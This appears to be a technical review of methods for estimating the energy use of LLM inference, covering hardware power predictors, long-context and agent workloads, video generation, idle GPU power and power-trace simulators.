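On unseen chips, WattGPU's power rankings scored 0.95 for batch work and 0.76 for live serving, while ranking by rated power scored 0.96 and 0.60. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.76 means 88% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.60 means 80%. For time per token, the simple formula ranked unseen chips better than WattGPU (0.88 against 0.78 in live serving), although its errors were more than three times as large. A planner who only needs to know which of two unfamiliar chips is faster can divide the model's size by each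 chip's memory bandwidth.

Suppose a planner wants to serve Llama 3.1 8B to a few users, at no more than 25 milliseconds per token. The L4 has a rated power of only 72 watts, but it is too slow, because reading the 16 gigabytes of weights alone takes about 54 milliseconds. The same read takes 17 milliseconds on the A30 and 4 on the H100. In the Watt Counts measurements, the A30 drew 43% less power than the H100 at low load, although the H100 would look better in a comparison of specifications because it does twice as much arithmetic per watt of rated power. This is probably because a lightly used GPU spends most of its time waiting, and a larger one draws more power while it waits.

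With a gap that wide, the prediction for the A30 would have to be 27% too high and the one for the H100 27% too low to reverse their ranking. When two chips are close enough for ordinary errors to swap them, picking the wrong one wastes little energy.

The ranking depends on the load. Caravaca and colleagues sent 50 prompts at a time to OPT 13B and measured 0.08 watt-hours per prompt on one H100 and 0.18 on two L4s, so a busy service might use less energy on the large chip. A planner also can't calculate total emissions from a ranking without the energy figure.

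### LLMCO2, R-ICE and SEAL

Fu and colleagues had found errors above 100% when they counted only arithmetic, so they built LLMCO2 to include data movement and the chip's limits. It represents a transformer layer as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and links show which operations use its results. For each node, the researchers calculate the arithmetic, the memory traffic, the data sent between chips and the highest speed the chip could reach, separately for prefill and decode. A graph neural network, which combines information along the links, then estimates energy use from these values.

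The requests came from records of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the median chat request had 1,020 input tokens and 129 output tokens. Batches contained only one or two requests, so the results apply to a service that hardly uses batching.

LLMCO2's average error was 15.5%, compared with 28.5% and 31.9% for two older learned predictors. Of its individual predictions, 46% were within 10% of the measurement, but 26% were off by more than 30%. The reported average error for the Qwen2 models is 6.3%, even though a fifth of the predictions for them were off by more than 30%. If the published figures all describe the same test set, these and the smaller errors put the Qwen2 average at 9.6% or more, so 6.3% can't be right. Correcting it would raise the overall error only slightly.

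The training data came from three GPUs, the L4, A100 and H100, and the test data also included the T4. The T4 tests predictions on unseen hardware, but the paper gives no separate error for it. The T4 is also a fairly easy test, because its memory bandwidth and rated power are within about 7% of the L4's.

R-ICE, from Sikand and colleagues, required no new measurements. It fits three regressions to results from HELM, a public benchmark of language models. They predict the number of chips from fewer than 15 data points, the time to process the input from about 400, and the time per output token from 10. R-ICE then multiplies the total time by an assumed fraction of rated power.

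R-ICE had a 15.3% error in energy on 46 measurements from a different benchmark, LLM-Perf, which is a harder test than ordinary cross-validation. But its error in time was 22.9%, even though it calculates energy from time. The errors in time and in assumed power must have partly cancelled, and they might not elsewhere. R-ICE covers only the A100, so it hasn't been tested on an unseen chip.

Much of the same group then built SEAL, described in *SEALing the Gap* (Pathania, Mehra and colleagues, 2026). They merged LLM-Perf with a public leaderboard of test scores, which gave them 3,042 observations. SEAL's seven inputs include request length, model size, type of GPU, time per token and scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. In tenfold cross-validation, its errors were 5.4% for prefill and 7.0% for decode. The largest model in the data has 111 billion parameters. For larger models, a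 separate version had errors of 25% for prefill and 32% for decode.

LLM-Perf lists many models several times with different optimisations. If the researchers divided the observations at random, variants of the same model would have appeared in both the training and test data, and the lower errors would overstate how accurate the predictions are.

The group also compared SEAL with measurements of two Llama 2 models by Wilkins, Keshav and Mortier (2024), in *Offline Energy-Optimal LLM Serving*. SEAL's estimates were 426 joules against a measured 350, and 707 against 602. The SEAL paper gives errors of 19.5% and 16.0%, calculated by dividing the difference by the average of the estimate and the measurement. Dividing by the measurement, as MAPE does, gives 21.6% and 17.4%. SEAL was not tested on a held-out chip. It also needs the time per token, so the planner must either run the model or time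 somebody else's copy.

### Hybrid predictors and long inputs

A hybrid predictor uses formulas for the parts of a model that are easy to describe and machine learning for the rest. In August 2026, Shokoufa, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy*, presented one called HYMELL, which works in three steps:

1. Formulas estimate the time and energy of basic operations, such as a matrix multiplication, from their dimensions.
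2. Small neural networks combine those estimates into figures for the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, and add overheads that the formulas miss.
3. Another small network predicts the whole model's time and energy from the layer figures, the number of layers, the batch size and the length of the request.

The group measured about 1,200 model configurations on an H100. On configurations left out of training, the error in predicted energy was 10–11% for dense models and 13% for mixture-of-experts models. The first two steps had average errors of 2–6%, so much of the error seems to come from combining the parts. On a second GPU, the RTX A6000, the error was 8.6% after the researchers measured that GPU and retrained the predictor. This shows that the method can be repeated on another chip, but it doesn't test predictions for an unseen one.

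Most of these studies used short requests. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, tested inputs of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, which are more typical of coding agents and document search. They ran Mistral-Small-2603, a mixture-of-experts model with 119 billion parameters of which 6 billion are active, on two or four GPUs. With two H200s handling one request at a time, they fitted this formula, in watt-hours:

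**energy = 0.0766 + 3.47 × 10⁻⁶ × input + 9.97 × 10⁻¹¹ × input² + 5.67 × 10⁻⁴ × output + 8.59 × 10⁻⁹ × input × output**

For 1,000 output tokens, the formula estimates 0.77 watt-hours with 10,000 input tokens, 2.8 with 100,000 and 7.0 with 200,000. The squared term, which the SIMPLE law leaves out, is larger than the linear input term above about 35,000 input tokens. A formula without the squared term gave values below the measurements beyond about 150,000 tokens. The estimate of 2.8 watt-hours is about a fourteenth of Bahi's reference value for an input of 100,000 tokens, but the estimate covers only the GPUs and is for a model with few active parameters.

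The formula's R² is 0.995, but this measures its fit to the data used to fit its coefficients, after the researchers removed outliers. They fitted separate coefficients for each of 15 combinations of hardware and batch size and did not test the formulas on a chip or model outside that data.

They also used the formulas to estimate the energy of the same model on Mistral's own servers. They timed its responses, found the local set-up with the most similar timings and assumed that the energy use matched too. The closest match was the pair of H200s handling one request at a time. A commercial service almost certainly handles many requests together, so the true energy per request is probably lower.

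### Why the error figures can't be ranked

| Source | What the planner must supply | Test | Error | Unseen chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WattGPU* | Specifications, type of load | Each chip left out | Power: 3.4% batch, 13.5% live (medians) | Yes |
| Caravaca and colleagues | Specifications, request length, batch size | One model left out | Energy: 10.5% | No |
| Fu and colleagues (LLMCO2) | Specifications, request length, batch size | Test set with one extra chip | Energy: 15.5% | Yes, but no separate error |
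| Sikand and colleagues (R-ICE) | Parameter count, request length | 46 results from another benchmark | Energy: 15.3% | No |
| Pathania and colleagues (SEAL) | Model size, chip, request length, time per token, test scores | Tenfold cross-validation | Energy: 5–7%, or 25–32% for larger models | No |
| Shokoufa and colleagues (HYMELL) | Model dimensions, request length, batch size | Model configurations left out | Energy: 10–13% | No |
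| Krupp and colleagues | Request length, after measuring the set-up | None on new data | R² of 0.99 or above | No |

The errors in this table for WattGPU (3.4%) and LLMCO2 (15.5%) are not directly comparable. WattGPU's figure is for power, which is easier to predict than energy because it leaves out time. It is also a median, while LLMCO2's is an average, and a few very bad predictions can raise an average a lot but hardly affect a median. WattGPU's errors range from 1.6% to 24.9% depending on the quantity predicted, the load and the test.

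Comparing predictors by R² is no more reliable. Two that Caravaca and colleagues trained had almost the same R², 0.966 and 0.971, but average errors of 93% and 9.5%. R² depends mostly on the requests that use the most energy, while percentage error counts every request equally, so a predictor that does badly on small requests can still have an excellent R².

It is better to judge each predictor by how much it improves on a simple method tested on the same data. WattGPU has roughly half the error of such a method for live serving on a new chip, and LLMCO2 has roughly half the error of the older learned predictors.

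### Where the predictors break

Planners usually want predictions for a chip newer than any in the data, which is harder than predicting for a chip left out of the training data, as *WattGPU* did. When *WattGPU* left out an old chip, it still trained on newer ones. Six of the eight GPUs also had a sibling with the same architecture in the training data, such as the H200 for the H100. A tougher test would train only on chips released up to 2022 and predict the ones from 2023 and 2024. The decision trees would treat a chip from 2026 as if it came from 2024. Since the time predictor isn't scaled as the power predictor is, it could hardly predict that a chip would be much faster than the fastest one measured.

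Most of the predictors are also trained on readings from the GPU's internal sensor. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, found that these readings are not enough to account for a full system's energy use.

A predictor trained on dense models would underestimate the energy use of a mixture-of-experts model if the planner entered its active parameters, and overestimate it if the planner entered the total. Caravaca and colleagues measured a dense and a mixture-of-experts Qwen1.5 model on one H100. Both have about 14 billion parameters, but the mixture-of-experts model activates only 2.7 billion of them, about a fifth. It used just 36% less energy per prompt than the dense model in large batches and 48% less with a single prompt.

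Data from single chips don't include the energy that several chips use to exchange results and wait for one another. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction for Parallelized LLM Inference with PIE-P* (Dutt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured this energy with a power meter on a four-GPU server. Its predictor, PIE-P, had an average error of 17.6%, which rose to 36.9% without the measurements of waiting time. The bilinear formula of Wilkins and colleagues, which had an R² above 0.96 in the original study, was off by 58.8%.

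PIE-P's error was 16–25% for model sizes left out of training and 24–28% for whole model families left out. But its inputs include the running time and the GPU's energy reading, so the model being estimated has to run first. Dutt and colleagues also describe PIE-P as hardware-dependent. If the planner's chip is one that Caravaca and colleagues measured, their predictor may be a better choice for a large model, because it takes the number of GPUs as an input and draws on measurements of up to 32 GPUs at once.

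Most predictors don't take serving software as an input, so their predictions stay the same even when a change of software alters the real energy use. According to *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, well-chosen optimisations can reduce energy use by up to 73%, though their effect depends heavily on the workload, the software and the chip. HYMELL's training data come from a general-purpose library, so its estimates in joules could be many times too high for a service that uses vLLM or TensorRT-LLM. Its comparisons between models may be more reliable.

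Idle time can cause a larger error than any of the percentages in the table. *WattGPU* cites measurements from large operators in which GPUs were idle with a job loaded for 14–76% of the time, accounting for 7–65% of their energy use. When idling accounts for 65% of the energy, the true energy per request is nearly three times the estimate from active periods alone, and at 7% it is only 8% higher. LLMCO2, R-ICE, SEAL and HYMELL estimate the energy of active work, and EcoLogits, a tool for hosted models, also leaves out idle power. WattGPU's power figures for live serving include it, but only for the two arrival rates in its data. To turn any of these predictions into a yearly total, a planner who expects different traffic needs an estimate of how often requests will arrive or a simulated power trace.

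## Forecasting the workload: requests, output length, agents and video

To use an energy formula, a planner needs the number of requests and the length of each one, but neither is known before launch. A wrong guess about them can cause a much larger error than the formula itself. The SIMPLE law is off by about 13% on average for an unfamiliar model, whereas lengthening an answer from 500 to 2,000 tokens raises the law's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B nearly fivefold.

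### Estimating lengths before launch

The logs of a similar service are usually the best starting point. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes medians from earlier studies of ordinary model requests: 750 input and 105 output tokens for text requests, and 1,050 input and 80 output tokens for requests that include other media. SIMPLE gives about 19 joules for a text request of that size on Llama 3.1 8B.

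Without such logs, a planner can run a pilot with a small group and record the lengths, but the group must resemble the eventual users. Liu and colleagues found five types of users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and consumption across the types ranged from 23,000 to 1.1 million tokens per turn. A turn is one message from the user and all the work the assistant does in response. A pilot with only the keenest developers would make the forecast many times too high.

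Using only the average answer length slightly underestimates energy use, because energy grows faster than length. Suppose half the answers have 100 tokens and half have 900 (invented figures). With a 500-token input, SIMPLE gives an average of 36.7 joules per answer, 8% more than if every answer had the average length of 500 tokens.

Using the median length is a worse mistake. The median Copilot turn uses 227,600 input tokens, but a few enormous turns raise the average to 582,500. Multiplying the median by the number of turns would give only 39% of the actual total of input tokens.

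A planner's predictions of answer length only need to be right on average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over millions of requests. A limit on output length also caps the energy an answer can use.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text counts as output even if the user never sees it. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues used SIMPLE to estimate how much energy Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, uses when reasoning through AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. They took accuracy figures from an earlier study that varied the amount of reasoning.

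| Output tokens | Accuracy | Estimated energy per problem (J) | Accuracy points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 | 25.8 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 | 20.3 |

Output increases 5.8-fold from the first row to the last, and energy increases 25-fold. Nearly all of the increase in energy comes from rereading the KV cache, which accounts for about 2,150 of the 2,265 joules in the last row.

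The data behind SIMPLE stop at 4,096 output tokens, so the last three rows are extrapolations, but they are at least physically plausible. Generating 11,896 tokens means reading about 8.3 trillion bytes of cache, which takes an H100 at least 2.5 seconds. At the chip's rated 700 watts, that would use about 1,700 joules.

In another example from the same study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B used less energy than a model with less than a quarter as many parameters. It reached 44% accuracy with 8,145 tokens and an estimated 1,363 joules. To compare reasoning models, a planner needs to know both the joules per token and how many tokens each model writes to reach the required accuracy.

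### Coding agents

A coding agent calls a model, uses a tool such as a file search or a test run, adds the result to its input and calls the model again. Liu and colleagues analysed a week of Copilot use from June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 761 million model calls. Users started only 13% of the calls directly, and the agent started the rest. The average turn contained 6.6 calls and the average session 40.6, so a forecast that counts only the users' messages will miss most of the calls.

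The median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. Most of the input was old material, such as the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Servers avoid processing this material again by using prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache from one call for the next. The median number of cached tokens was 63,000, leaving about 5,000 new ones.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied SIMPLE to these numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, with 247 output tokens in each case:

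| | Short context | Agent, no caching | Agent, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 5,000 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Input tokens already cached | 0 | 0 | 63,000 |
| Prefill (J) | 88.8 | 1,207.8 | 88.8 |
| KV cache reads (J) | 43.2 | 573.8 | 573.8 |
| Next-token cost (J) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **Total (J)** | **138** | **1,788** | **669** |

Caching removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the chip still has to read the whole 68,000-token cache for every token it generates. This is why the cached call uses 4.8 times as much energy as the short one.

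The short-context case is the agent's call without its cached input, not a typical chat request. The cached agent call uses about 35 times as much energy as a median text request, which uses 19 joules.

### Testing the estimates for long inputs

SIMPLE's data also stop at 4,096 input tokens, so all three totals are extrapolations, and the agent cases go more than 16 times beyond the data. Its figure for KV cache reads, 574 joules, is fairly close to an estimate from the hardware's ratings. The call reads about 2.2 trillion bytes of cache, which would take around 460 joules at full memory speed and rated power.

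The other two terms are probably too low. SIMPLE leaves out the input² term, which at 68,000 tokens requires about three times as much arithmetic as the part of prefill that SIMPLE includes, by the study's count of operations. Caching doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still compares each of the 5,000 new tokens with the 63,000 cached ones. If energy use is proportional to arithmetic, prefill takes about 360 joules, not 89.

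The next-token energy estimate assumes large batches, but the cache for one such call takes up about 9 gigabytes, so an H100 has room for only seven caches alongside the model's weights. If seven requests shared each reading of the weights, the readings would use around 120 joules per request at rated power, compared with SIMPLE's estimate of 6 joules. With both corrections, the cached call would use roughly 1,050 joules instead of 669.

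Krupp and colleagues measured energy use for inputs of this length, and their fitted formula gives about 3,800 joules for 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens, twice SIMPLE's figure without caching. The comparison is imperfect because their mixture-of-experts model is much larger, it handled one request at a time and no output was shorter than 500 tokens. But the squared input term contributes about 1,660 joules, twice as much as the linear one, which supports the view that SIMPLE shouldn't have dropped it. They deliberately prevented caching, so their data can't be used to check the 669 joules. The data also can't be used to check the estimates for reasoning, because the outputs end at 2,000 tokens.

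### From one call to a session

The savings from caching depend on what users do between messages. In the Copilot traces, the median share of input served from the cache was 95% or more when the user replied within two minutes. It fell to about 70% after a pause of two to ten minutes and almost to zero after longer ones. After a switch to another model, the average share was 8%, because one model can't use another's cache. A planner therefore has to forecast the share of cached input too. SIMPLE's results with and without caching differ by a factor of 2.7.

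A second set of logs suggests that agent calls can be even longer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 357,000 calls from their own group's use of two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median call had 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new ones and 214 output tokens. The output count includes reasoning tokens, which the Copilot counts leave out. Reasoning tokens made up 41% of Codex's output, so 247 output tokens is probably too low for the median Copilot call. The *TraceLab* logs cover only 43 developers, who were building and testing research software, so their habits may not be typical.

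The difference between medians and averages is especially large for agents. The median session has 15 calls, which use 2.8 watt-hours at 669 joules each. Dividing the average tokens per turn by the average calls per turn gives about 88,000 input tokens per call, 83,000 of them cached, and 600 output tokens. SIMPLE estimates about 1,950 joules for such a call, so an average session of 40.6 calls uses 22 watt-hours. Total energy is the number of sessions multiplied by this average, which is eight times the figure for the median session.

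Both figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters. The leading coding agents use much larger models, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and Bahi's reference value of 150 watt-hours for one coding task.

### Predicting how many tokens an agent will use

One way to forecast an agent's token use is to ask the agent. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 real programming problems and estimate how many tokens they would need to solve them. The correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model underestimated its use overall. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

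Human judgement is also only a rough guide. Ranking the problems by experts' estimates of how long each would take a programmer agreed only modestly with ranking them by tokens used (a Kendall's τ of 0.32). This is partly because token use varies by chance. Bai and colleagues report that two runs of the same task can differ by a factor of 30, although the highest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest.

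Running the task once works better. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave five programming tasks to an agent using the Kimi K3 model. Each task had 11 descriptions, from a full specification to a raw error message, and the agent worked at three levels of reasoning effort. The predictor works in three steps:

1. From four of the tasks, it learns how expensive each combination of description and effort is compared with the task's average.
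2. The agent does the fifth task once, with a full description and low effort.
3. The predictor uses the cost of that run to scale the learned pattern, which gives an estimate for the other 32 combinations.

| Pilot runs | Cost of the runs | Median error | Predictions within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 161% | 25% |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% |

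The first pilot run brings most of the improvement, but even after that run, a budget has to be 1.9 times the predicted cost to cover the actual cost in 90% of cases.

This evidence is limited to five tasks and one model. The method also predicts the cost of a task the planner already has, but a new service will receive tasks nobody has seen yet. For a service, it is more useful to run a varied sample of realistic tasks and average their costs. The sample should use the reasoning effort planned for launch, because the typical cost of a run rose from $0.12 at low effort to $0.56 at the maximum. Shortening a full task description to a brief account of what the user wants raised the typical cost by only 30%.

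Smékal predicts monetary cost, which is a poor proxy for energy use. In these runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens and 51% of the cost. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, output made up only 11% of the cost, and cached input 60%. These shares depend on price lists, which don't necessarily track energy use. A planner should therefore record the number of new input, cached input and output tokens in each pilot call and use those counts in an energy formula.

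### Images and video

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over a number of steps. Each step runs the network on the whole picture or clip, so twice as many steps take about twice the energy. A higher resolution or a longer clip gives the network more to process in every step. In models that use attention, the network also compares all the parts with one another, so energy grows faster than the number of pixels or frames. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that this growth is close to quadratic for current video models. Doubling the length of a clip can therefore take nearly four times the energy.

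The energy use of a video request is easier to forecast than that of a text request, because the service's designers choose the number of steps and can limit resolution and duration. Batching also affects energy use less for video. Coignion and colleagues cite measurements in which the energy per video varied by only 3.3% between batches of one and four, so a small test predicts the energy use of a large service better for video than for text.

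Published figures still differ widely. Kim and colleagues cite 1,141 joules of GPU energy for one 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and 3.4 million joules for a five-second clip from the open model CogVideoX. By these figures, the clip uses about 3,000 times as much energy as the image, though the review gives a ratio of 700, which doesn't match its own numbers. The clip's energy use equals 944 watt-hours, whereas other researchers measured about 90 watt-hours for a short video.

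Coignion and colleagues estimate an average of 24.4 watt-hours of GPU energy per video in 2026. They began with timings of a small open model on an H100 and adjusted them for the resolutions and durations that people use. They then multiplied the result by 0.279 because commercial services run more efficient software. That factor comes from a single published estimate for one commercial model, so the 24.4 watt-hour estimate could easily be fairly inaccurate.

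Including idle chips, servers, cooling, training and storage, the total is about 100 watt-hours per video. Training accounts for about a third of this. A planner who deploys an existing model would leave out training and use roughly 67 watt-hours per video, which already includes the building's overhead.

In the study's main scenario, the GPU energy needed to generate an average video rises 8.8-fold, to 214 watt-hours, by 2030. Longer and sharper videos alone would raise it 20.9-fold, but better chips and software offset part of the increase. If resolution and duration stay at 2026 levels, the energy per video falls to 10.2 watt-hours. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a guess about the length and resolution of the videos people will request.

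The scenario's assumed efficiency gains may be too low. It has software improving by only about 10% a year, while the IEA reports a tenfold yearly fall in the energy used for a given AI task. If video generation improved anywhere near that fast, the energy per video would fall even as clips became longer and sharper.

### Demand that appears or disappears suddenly

The number of videos is hard to establish even after the fact. Coignion and colleagues recorded the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video service, for 54 days, and followed a counter on the website of HeyGen, another provider. Together these implied 133 million videos a year. Figures published by six other companies add up to 6.2 billion, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. A forecast based only on the two services the researchers could observe would have missed about 98% of the total.

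The study's description of a typical video uses resolutions and durations from Sora's feed, but OpenAI closed Sora shortly after the recording ended. A planner who had sized hardware for Sora's growth would have overestimated demand, because requests stopped when the service closed.

By contrast, forecasters could not have predicted the surge in Ghibli-style images in 2024–2025 from the logs of earlier months, because the demand came from a fashion that hadn't started yet. People used image generators to imitate the look of films by Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, and the fashion spread through social media. *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI* (Kausar, Latif and colleagues, 2025) estimates with its carbon calculator, G-TRACE, that the trend used 4,309 megawatt-hours and emitted 2,068 tonnes of CO2.

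That total is very uncertain. Kausar and colleagues list 10 to 15 watt-hours per image for two well-known generators, but their table of emissions by country implies about 165. At 165 watt-hours per image, 4,309 megawatt-hours would be enough for about 26 million images. It would be enough for 290 to 430 million at 10 to 15 watt-hours, and almost 14 billion at the 1,141 joules (about 0.32 watt-hours) that Kim and colleagues cite.

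A planner can't forecast a craze like this from past use, but can decide in advance how to respond. A daily limit on images per user, or a lower resolution and fewer steps at busy times, would keep energy use within a planned maximum.

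## From single requests to the power drawn by a site

Multiplying the energy of one request by the number of requests leaves out the electricity a site uses between requests. At an estimated 34 joules each, a million short requests a day to Llama 3.1 8B use 9.4 kilowatt-hours. That is an average of less than 400 watts, so a single H100 seems enough. But the planner may want a spare chip in case that one fails. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100, so a spare adds 1.7 kilowatt-hours a day, or 18%, without serving any requests.

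The 34-joule estimate is also based on large batches, but real batches grow when requests surge and shrink afterwards. The site's peak power depends on whether its servers are busy at the same time, and cooling adds to the total. A planner can estimate these effects with a simulated power trace, which shows power draw over time.

### How much energy idle chips use

An idle GPU draws far more power if a program is loaded on it. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs in a university cluster every second for 31 days. They counted a GPU as "execution-idle" if a program was loaded but the GPU did almost no computing or data transfer for at least five seconds. In one job, an L40S drew about 110 watts in this state and 35 watts after the program ended. The GPU keeps its clock speed high so it can respond quickly,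 and in a separate test the clock speed was still high after 34 minutes.

Over all jobs of at least two hours, this kind of idling took up about 19% of the time that programs were running and 10.7% of the energy. Live serving was much worse than other work:

| Workload | Idle share of time | Idle share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster: live serving | 61% | 48% |
| University cluster: training | 13% | 6% |
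| University cluster: batch inference | 12% | 7% |
| Replay: Azure coding | 76% | 65% |
| Replay: BurstGPT chat | 72% | 52% |
| Replay: Azure chat | 29% | 17% |
| Replay: Qwen reasoning | 18% | 8% |
| Replay: Qwen chat | 14% | 7% |

The 14–76% range that *WattGPU* cites comes from the replays, not from meter readings in the companies' own data centres. Lei and colleagues took public records of request times and lengths and ran matching requests through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on L40S GPUs for 30 minutes. They counted every gap between requests, however short. Short coding requests often left the GPUs idle, while reasoning requests kept them busy for longer.

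Much of this idle power may be avoidable. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) found that a GPU's clock goes to full speed as soon as a program opens a connection to the chip, even if there is no work to do. This adds 26 to 67 watts per GPU, or roughly 230 to 590 kilowatt-hours a year. The amount of memory the model occupies makes no measurable difference. One driver setting removed at least 95% of the extra power, with no measured delay on the H100 and A100. A planner should therefore find out whether the operator will use it.

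Sending the work to fewer chips also saves energy, but it can slow responses. When Lei and colleagues concentrated the Azure coding requests on a few of eight GPUs, energy use fell by 44%. But the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% with four busy GPUs and by 93% with two.

Large operators seem to lose less energy to idle machines. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes 10% of the energy of a median Gemini text prompt to idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges and failures. The AI chips account for 58%, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, and cooling and other overhead for 8%. Google moves models between machines as demand changes, which a company with one model on two servers can't do.

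The 10% may be too low for the whole service. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median partly because prompts to little-used models use disproportionate energy and distort the average. A site's electricity bill includes the energy those prompts use.

### Adding power to a serving simulator

A serving simulator imitates the software that queues requests, groups them into batches and runs them on the chips. Vidur, a widely used one, predicts speed but not power. Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues added a power function to Vidur in *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (July 2025) and passed the results to Vessim, which simulates an energy system with solar panels, a battery and a grid connection.

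The user chooses the model, the chips, the batch limit, the arrival rate and the distribution of request lengths. For each stage of each batch, Vidur then calculates the duration and the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the model actually uses. The power function turns MFU into watts:

**power = idle power + (peak power − idle power) × (MFU ÷ 0.45)^0.7**

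For an A100, the group set idle power at 100 watts and peak power at 400. An MFU of 10% gives 205 watts, and 45% gives the full 400. The exponent is below 1, so power rises quickly at first and then levels off. For each stage, the simulator multiplies the power by the duration, the number of GPUs and the PUE, then adds up the results. That sum covers only the time when a batch is running, so the planner has to add idle energy separately.

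In one experiment, the group simulated 16,384 requests to Llama 3 8B at different arrival rates. Total energy fell as requests came faster and formed larger batches, then levelled off at about 0.5 kilowatt-hours once the rate passed eight requests a second.

The group did not check the power function against measurements. They chose the exponent of 0.7 because it seemed plausible and took the idle and peak values from published specifications and benchmarks. A year later, one of them helped test the underlying idea. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured almost 3,000 training runs on six GPUs and fitted a straight line between MFU and power for each GPU. The average error ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. It fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, though this is the error on the data used for fitting. Every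 type of GPU needs its own line, so someone has to test each type before the method can estimate its power.

MFU stops being a good guide when the chip is waiting for memory. The last column of this table applies the July 2025 formula to the average MFU that Enskat and Wiesner measured on the A100:

| Batch size | Measured MFU | Measured power | Power from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 189 W | 111 W |
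| 128 | 28.1% | 307 W | 316 W |

The formula works well for the large batch but underestimates power by 41% for the batch of one. These were training runs, but decode is also limited by memory, so the formula probably underestimates decode power too. Enskat and Wiesner suggest adding a measure of memory traffic.

### The 69.2% solar offset

To demonstrate the link with Vessim, Özcan and colleagues simulated 400,000 requests to Llama 2 7B in northern California, with 600 watts of solar panels and a 100 watt-hour battery. The service used 5.90 kilowatt-hours. The panels generated 4.15, and the service took 1.81 from the grid. Together these slightly exceed the energy used, probably because of the battery. With grid electricity alone, emissions would have been 2.47 kilograms of CO2. The panels cut this by 69.2%, to 0.76 kilograms.

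The 69.2% offset mostly reflects how large the panels were compared with the load. The battery had little effect because it could hold less than 2% of the energy the service used. The simulation also leaves out ordinary processors and memory, so a real service would use more energy. If it used 20% more and the grid supplied the difference, the offset would be about 58%. The case shows that the two simulators work together, but that percentage can't be assumed for another site.

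*LLMServingSim 2.0* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer simulator that includes the rest of the server. It gives each AI chip three power levels (idle, standby and active), calculates energy for memory and data links from how much data moves, and treats most other parts as drawing constant power. On a server with four RTX A6000 GPUs, its estimate of total energy differed from measurements by 1.34% on average. But the test was only three bursts of ten requests, a minute apart, and the unused GPUs drew constant power throughout, which makes the total easier to predict. The simulator also needs measurements of each combination of model and chip, which take up to about two hours on a single device.

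### From a request schedule to a power trace

Simulating every batch on hundreds of servers is slow and requires details that a planner may not have. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, use a shortcut. They observed that a server's power depends mainly on how many requests it is handling and whether a new one has just arrived. Their method has six steps:

1. The planner supplies a schedule with the arrival time, input length and output length of every request, from logs or a simulation.
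2. The method estimates how long each request stays active. Prefill time depends on the input length, and decode time is the output length multiplied by the time per token. A server handles up to 64 requests at once, and the rest wait in a queue.
3. Every quarter of a second, it counts the active requests and the change since the last count. A rise suggests that a prefill is under way.
4. A small neural network uses these two numbers to estimate the probability of each of 8 to 12 operating states, which range from idle to full load. The method picks a state at random according to those probabilities.
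5. It draws a GPU power value at random from the range measured in that state. For mixture-of-experts models, the value also depends on the previous one.
6. It adds up the servers, with a constant 1 kilowatt each for everything other than GPUs, and multiplies the total by the PUE.

The number of active requests explains why power doesn't rise in proportion to traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes 15 seconds. Two requests a second keep an average of 30 active, and four a second keep 60 active, close to the server's limit of 64. At five a second the server can't keep up, so a queue forms. Power then stays near its maximum however long the queue gets, and remains there after traffic falls until the server has cleared the queue.

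A simpler method uses a look-up table with one fixed power level each for prefill, decode, a mixture of the two, and idling. Prefill typically draws 80–90% of rated power and decode 40–60%. But requests overlap, and the real power often falls between the fixed levels.

For dense models, the average error in total GPU energy ranged from 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5% for Llama 3.1 405B. For OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which use a mixture of experts, it was about 11%. Their power also depends on which experts each token uses, which can't be determined from a count of active requests.

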